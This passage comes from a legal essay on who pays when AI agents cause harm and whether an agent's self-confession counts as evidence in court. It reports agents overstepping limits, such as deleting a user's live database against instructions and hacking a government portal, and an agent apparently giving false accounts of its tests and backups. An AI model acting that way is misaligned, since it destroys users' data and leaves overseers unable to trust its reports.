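The European Union has gone further than either state. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a company's own servers. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

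The directive's introductory text comes close to rejecting the autonomy defense outright. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that results. A court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether the product is defective.

Several rules would help someone whose agent had "panicked". The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the agent's logs. It must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, so a user might sue both the company that sold the agent and the one that trained its model. Neither company can reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the other, as a company might try to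 do in California. Either can still ask the court to reduce the damages because the victim was careless.

The people in the best-known incidents would get nothing for their data, though. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers lost data only if the victim didn't use it for professional purposes. That excludes Lemkin's business contacts, PocketOS's bookings and probably Baude's lecture notes. It would cover the family photographs that another agent deleted.

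### Ferguson and the man with the hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. An interviewer at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on September 25, 2026, asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Ferguson said that as long as he was chairman he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", the idea that they break loose and have "wills and desires of their own". He said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should bear the consequences. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) contains his remarks at length.

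By then, American officials were relying heavily on liability instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build, according to Stanciuc. On September 30, an FTC official said the agency would demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group METR, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices without proving the intent that hacking law requires.

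Ferguson's analogy is less hard on developers than it sounds, because it blames the person who wields the hammer rather than its maker. Ferguson seems to have had in mind developers that instruct their own agents, as in the security tests that led to several hacks. Those developers are also the users, so it makes sense to hold them responsible. When a customer gives the instructions, the analogy suggests that the customer is responsible.

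He also said that audit trails would show that the supposedly rogue agents had been told to do what they did. That doesn't fit the deletions well, because Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing, and a tool that acts against its user's instructions is defective. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) makes a similar point about PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules but stayed within the access it had. Brinsa argues that access usually determines how much damage an agent can do, so an investigator should ask who granted it as well as who gave the instructions.

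Brinsa also points out that none of this is law, and that Ferguson has taken a narrower position before. In September 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He thought a company selling a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. The FTC, by then under his leadership, set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan attributes the later change in tone to the hack of Hugging Face.

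### Harms that a developer could not foresee or control

The Rytr dissent reflects a serious objection to making developers pay. A developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and doesn't know which of them will connect it to a payroll system, leave a password with broad permissions in a file or skip their backups. Those customers decide what the agent can reach, so a developer that has to pay for the resulting harm is insuring risks it can't see or price. Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, told California legislators that a surge of lawsuits at every level of the industry would discourage investment. It also complained that AB 316 barred a defense before anyone had worked out when plaintiffs should be able to sue.

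Members of Congress disagree about how far to accept this objection. Stanciuc describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy under which developers would have to take reasonable steps to limit their models' ability to hack, or face liability. A developer could defend itself by showing that it took those steps, but a draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

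One argument for the stricter rule is that somebody has to bear the cost of an unforeseeable harm, and if the developer doesn't, the victim usually will, despite being even less able to foresee or control it. The developer can spread the cost across all its customers and is often the only party able to repair the model. Paying also doesn't have to mean accepting blame, because a company can owe some help with the damage even if nobody there did anything wrong, just as a man who breaks a vase through no fault of his own can.

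But the argument applies much better to a company that sells a finished agent than to one that supplies only a model. Replit, not Anthropic, decided what Replit's agent could do to a live database. A rule that made Anthropic pay for the whole loss could also weaken Replit's reason to protect the database, unless Anthropic could recover the money from Replit.

People who publish a model free of charge have the least control over it, since anybody can download it, alter it and connect it to anything. The European directive accordingly exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product and sells it, the company is liable for its defects, even though it didn't write the code.

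## What an agent's confession is worth as evidence in court

Suppose a user sues the company whose agent deleted his database. His lawyer offers as evidence a chat log in which the agent wrote, "I panicked and deleted the database without permission," and the company objects. No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI agent's account of its own harmful action, so most of this analysis extrapolates from existing American law. Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules.

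### Hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. But the federal rule defines a statement as a person's assertion, and an AI agent isn't a person.

A federal court in Tennessee applied this definition in *Malia v. State Farm* in July 2025. An insurer had refused to pay a claim, and it relied on a wind report from a system that combined AI with storm models, radar and observations. The policyholder called the report hearsay. According to Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, the court replied that the report contained raw data from a machine, and that federal appeals courts agree such data can't be hearsay. The court cited an earlier case about fax transmission logs.

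"I panicked" is very different from a fax log, but no person wrote either one, so the hearsay objection will probably fail. The company's best reply is that the agent was repeating what the user had typed. Internet Cases argues that if a person gives an AI factual claims and the AI restates them, the output may still count as that person's statement. When an agent echoes the user's question, as Replit's agent did, a company could object that the reply only repeats the plaintiff's own accusation. This objection wouldn't cover "panicked" if the agent used the word first, although the claim that it panicked has the least support.

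Experts disagree about whether hearsay law should cover AI statements. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), writing for the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He thinks hearsay law's many exceptions would sort good AI evidence from bad surprisingly well.

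The hearsay exceptions that seem closest to "I panicked" don't fit it well. Courts admit an "excited utterance", something a person says under the stress of a startling event, because she has little time to make things up. Haub Advocacy, a law school blog, objects that AI systems don't get startled. Even a human employee who said "I panicked" under questioning the next day would probably be too late. The exception for statements about one's own state of mind wouldn't help her either, since it covers what a person feels when she speaks, not what she remembers feeling.

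### Whether the company has admitted anything

The hearsay rule doesn't stop a party from using its opponent's own statements against it. These include what the opponent's employees and agents said about their work while they held the job. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person who acts for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent probably doesn't qualify.

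The plaintiff doesn't need to call an AI's words an admission as long as courts hold that they aren't hearsay, but might need to if courts adopted Bellin's proposal. An admission doesn't require firsthand knowledge, so the company couldn't exclude the confession by showing that the agent had no way of knowing whether it had panicked. It would have to persuade the jury to give the confession little weight. The company also couldn't easily offer statements by its agent that help it, such as "I was following the user's instructions", because a party generally can't use its own out-of-court statements to prove its case. That seems fair, since a developer could train its agent to write accounts that favor the developer. But the company might answer that the agent was working for the plaintiff, who had given it the task.

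Foreign courts have disagreed about whether a chatbot speaks for its company. The court in Hamm treated a chatbot's answers as the company's own. A Chinese court ruled the other way after a chatbot gave a user named Liang false information about a university campus. The chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake only after he produced official documents, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*. Liang sued and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as the company's agent, representative or messenger, and found that the company had taken reasonable care.

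These rulings are compatible if a company is responsible for what it has set a chatbot up to do. In the Hamm case, Aesthetify put its chatbot on its website to describe its services, whereas nobody had set up the Chinese chatbot to promise compensation. Reporting on its own work is an ordinary part of a coding agent's job, so the confession is more like the chatbot's statements in the Hamm case.

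Masad's post about the deletion may be better evidence for a plaintiff than the agent's confession. He was speaking as Replit's chief executive, so the post would count as the company's own statement, with no need to argue about whether a machine's output can count as one. It would support the claims about the deletion and the missing safeguard, but not the agent's claim that it panicked.

### Proving that the log is genuine

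The plaintiff also has to authenticate the log by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what he claims. This is usually easy, because he can testify that he saw the reply and saved it, and the company's copy should match. If he offers only a screenshot of the confession, the company can ask the court to admit the surrounding conversation too, so that jurors see the questions that led to it.

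The evidence needed to authenticate an agent's log depends on what the witness claims the log is. His testimony is enough to show that the agent wrote the words, but not that they accurately describe what the agent did. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a computer's output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". The software that saves chat messages can pass this test, but the model that composed them may not. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the complaint that this rule confuses authenticity with reliability. The two differ when an agent did write a confession but the confession is false.

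### Reliability and proposed Rule 707

If a human expert testified that an agent had deleted a database because of a state like panic, the judge would first have to check the expert's data and methods under Rule 702. A plaintiff who offers the agent's explanation instead might avoid that check. Proposed Rule 707, as first published in 2025, would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that would require an expert if a person gave it.

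The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only AI. Under the new draft, a party would have to give notice and ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof.

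Rule 707 is still a draft. Furman's committee did not recommend adopting it, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafters scheduled a symposium for October on whether they needed such a rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

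The redraft would probably treat the agent's account of what it did differently from its account of why. An ordinary witness can say that someone deleted a database, but explaining what caused a language model to run a command takes expertise. Rule 707 would therefore apply most clearly to "I panicked". The plaintiff would need an expert to testify that models report such states reliably, and the research on self-reports doesn't support that claim.

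Even without Rule 707, a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. It would often be better to admit the log and tell jurors they may use it to decide what the agent wrote, but not whether it panicked. Some of an agent's statements matter even if they are false. For example, a user who gave up on his data because of the agent's false advice would offer that advice as evidence because it was wrong.

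### Courts that have quoted an AI about itself

The closest case so far is *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in Delaware Superior Court. Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for defamation, alleging that its AI tools had invented accusations of sexual assault and other crimes against him. He also alleged that the AI had admitted to showing false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a bias that Google deliberately built in. Google argued that the admission about the users was unreliable because most of Starbuck's complaint was about how often the AI misrepresented the truth.

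In July the judge refused to dismiss the case. At that stage she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true, and she left open whether they were until both sides had exchanged evidence. Google's argument would also work against the plaintiff whose database was deleted. If he says that the agent lied about its tests and the backups, he will have to explain why jurors should believe what it said about the panic.

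In *In re Weber* (2024), a New York judge questioned an AI himself. The case was a dispute over a family trust in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County. An expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of damages, but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The judge put one investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to $951,000. When he asked whether it was reliable, Copilot replied "You bet," but also recommended checking with experts. The judge concluded that Copilot's developers recognized the need for human supervision.

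Copilot's three answers were much better evidence than its "You bet", because they showed how it performed rather than how it described itself. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the same approach would suit an agent's confession. An expert could rerun the session with and without the accusation, as Lemkin could have done.

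In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case from February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude weren't confidential legal communications, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026). In deciding this, he quoted Claude's statement that it wasn't a lawyer. That statement described Claude's general limits, which anyone can check without relying on Claude, and didn't explain a past action.

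Courts have more often used chat logs as evidence about the human. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) describes criminal cases in which investigators cited suspects' questions to chatbots. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* reports a Delaware business dispute in which the court quoted a chief executive's conversations with an AI tool and compared the tool's advice with what he then did. The plaintiff in our example should therefore expect the company to read his side of the log closely. If he had typed "stop asking me and just fix it" an hour before the deletion, the company would quote that to the jury.

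### If the agent had apologized

Many agents also apologize. Most American states have apology laws, which prevent parties from using certain expressions of sympathy to prove fault. Legislators wanted people, especially doctors, to be able to express regret without fear of a lawsuit, and most of these laws cover only health care. California's law covers accidents more generally, but only those that cause injury or death, so it wouldn't cover an apology for a deleted database. Even if someone had been hurt, it wouldn't protect the statement "I deleted the database without permission", because it protects expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault.

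In almost any civil matter, British Columbia's Apology Act prevents an apology from being used as evidence of fault, even if the apology admits fault. The Act covers apologies "by or on behalf of a person", so a company could argue that its agent had apologized on its behalf. That argument would be awkward for a company that also denied responsibility for its agent's statements, as Air Canada did with its chatbot in a case in the same province.

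Neither law mentions software. The usual reason for protecting apologies, fear of being sued, doesn't apply to an agent, but it may apply to the company that trains it. If apologies cost companies money in court, developers could train agents to stop apologizing or, worse, to stop admitting what they did. A sensible law would protect the agent's "I'm sorry" but let the court hear "I deleted your files", since the user needs that information whether or not he sues.

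### Commands, permissions and prompts

The plaintiff can prove most of his case without the confession if he can get the company's records:

| What the court needs to know | In the confession | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Which command ran, and when | "Deleted the database" | The session's command log and the database host's own log |
| Whether the user had allowed it | "Without permission" | The standing instructions and the user's messages |
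| Who gave the agent access to live data | Nothing | The access settings and the history of changes to them |
| Why the agent ran the command | "I panicked" | Any working notes from before the command, but often nothing |
| Whether the company had been warned | Nothing | Earlier complaints and test results |

The confession is also ambiguous about permission. The agent lacked the user's permission, but the system must have allowed the command, or it would have failed. A negligence claim depends heavily on who set up the agent's access, and the agent may not know who did.

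An automatic command log should also get past a hearsay objection more easily than the confession, because it closely resembles the fax log that the Tennessee court relied on. But a log contains only what somebody decided to record. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a tutorial for lawyers and records managers, points out that long before any dispute, engineers may have chosen to log one request in a hundred, delete records after 30 days, or leave out which version of the model answered. A log may show that a person approved a command without showing how long she looked at it. The plaintiff should therefore request the logs and ask how the company designed them. A log from another company, such as Railway's record of the request that deleted PocketOS's data, is useful because the agent's vendor didn't write it.

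The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records. High-risk AI systems must log events automatically, and the companies that develop and deploy them must keep the logs. Deployers must keep them for at least six months. An amendment in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems the act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent usually falls into neither group.

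Six months is also short because a lawsuit may begin years after the harm. A user who has lost data should write to the company at once and ask it to keep the full session, the access settings and the model version. American courts can penalize a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit, and a written request makes it hard for the company to claim it didn't expect to be sued.
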